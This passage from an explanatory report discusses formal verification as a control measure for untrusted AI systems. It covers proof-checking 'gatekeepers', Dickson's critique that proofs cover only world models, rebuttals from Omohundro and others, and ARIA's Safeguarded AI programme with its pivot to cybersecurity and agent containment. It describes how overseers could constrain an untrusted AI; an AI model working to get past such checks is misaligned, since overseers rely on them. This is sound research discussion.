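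This approach addresses a weakness of the other methods in this section, which constrain text, commands or internal calculations rather than their consequences. It also doesn't require anyone to trust the AI system. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a small, simple program can check it. An untrusted system could propose a design and a proof, and people would use the design only if the proof passed the check.

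Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to a model of the world and not to the world itself. Engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but those proofs did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

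Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall risk could then be just over 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly lower it.

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the body to start from. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, similarly describes such biological guarantees as wildly beyond current science.

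One reply to Dickson's post called this argument a straw man, because the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make listed pathogens. Steve Omohundro, whose work Dickson criticizes, commented that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Those forecasts came true, but a better theorem prover doesn't supply the missing biological knowledge or measurements.

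Another commenter pointed out that proving a program resists attack is much easier than proving it never harms anything else. A program could send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system that the program might affect.

Dalrymple launched the main public test of the approach, Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The program originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its proposals.

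The program has since moved £18 million from building specialized AI models to developing tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that paying a team to build specialized ones no longer made sense. In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient.

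In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, on problems including containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects will continue to their scheduled end.

Cybersecurity suits these methods better than biology does, because a program's behavior has an exact mathematical definition. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) describes the result as a proof that a system's behavior stays within its specification. Someone still has to write that specification, and Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. ARIA's program is therefore also developing tools that help people find hidden assumptions and test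 specifications on unusual cases.
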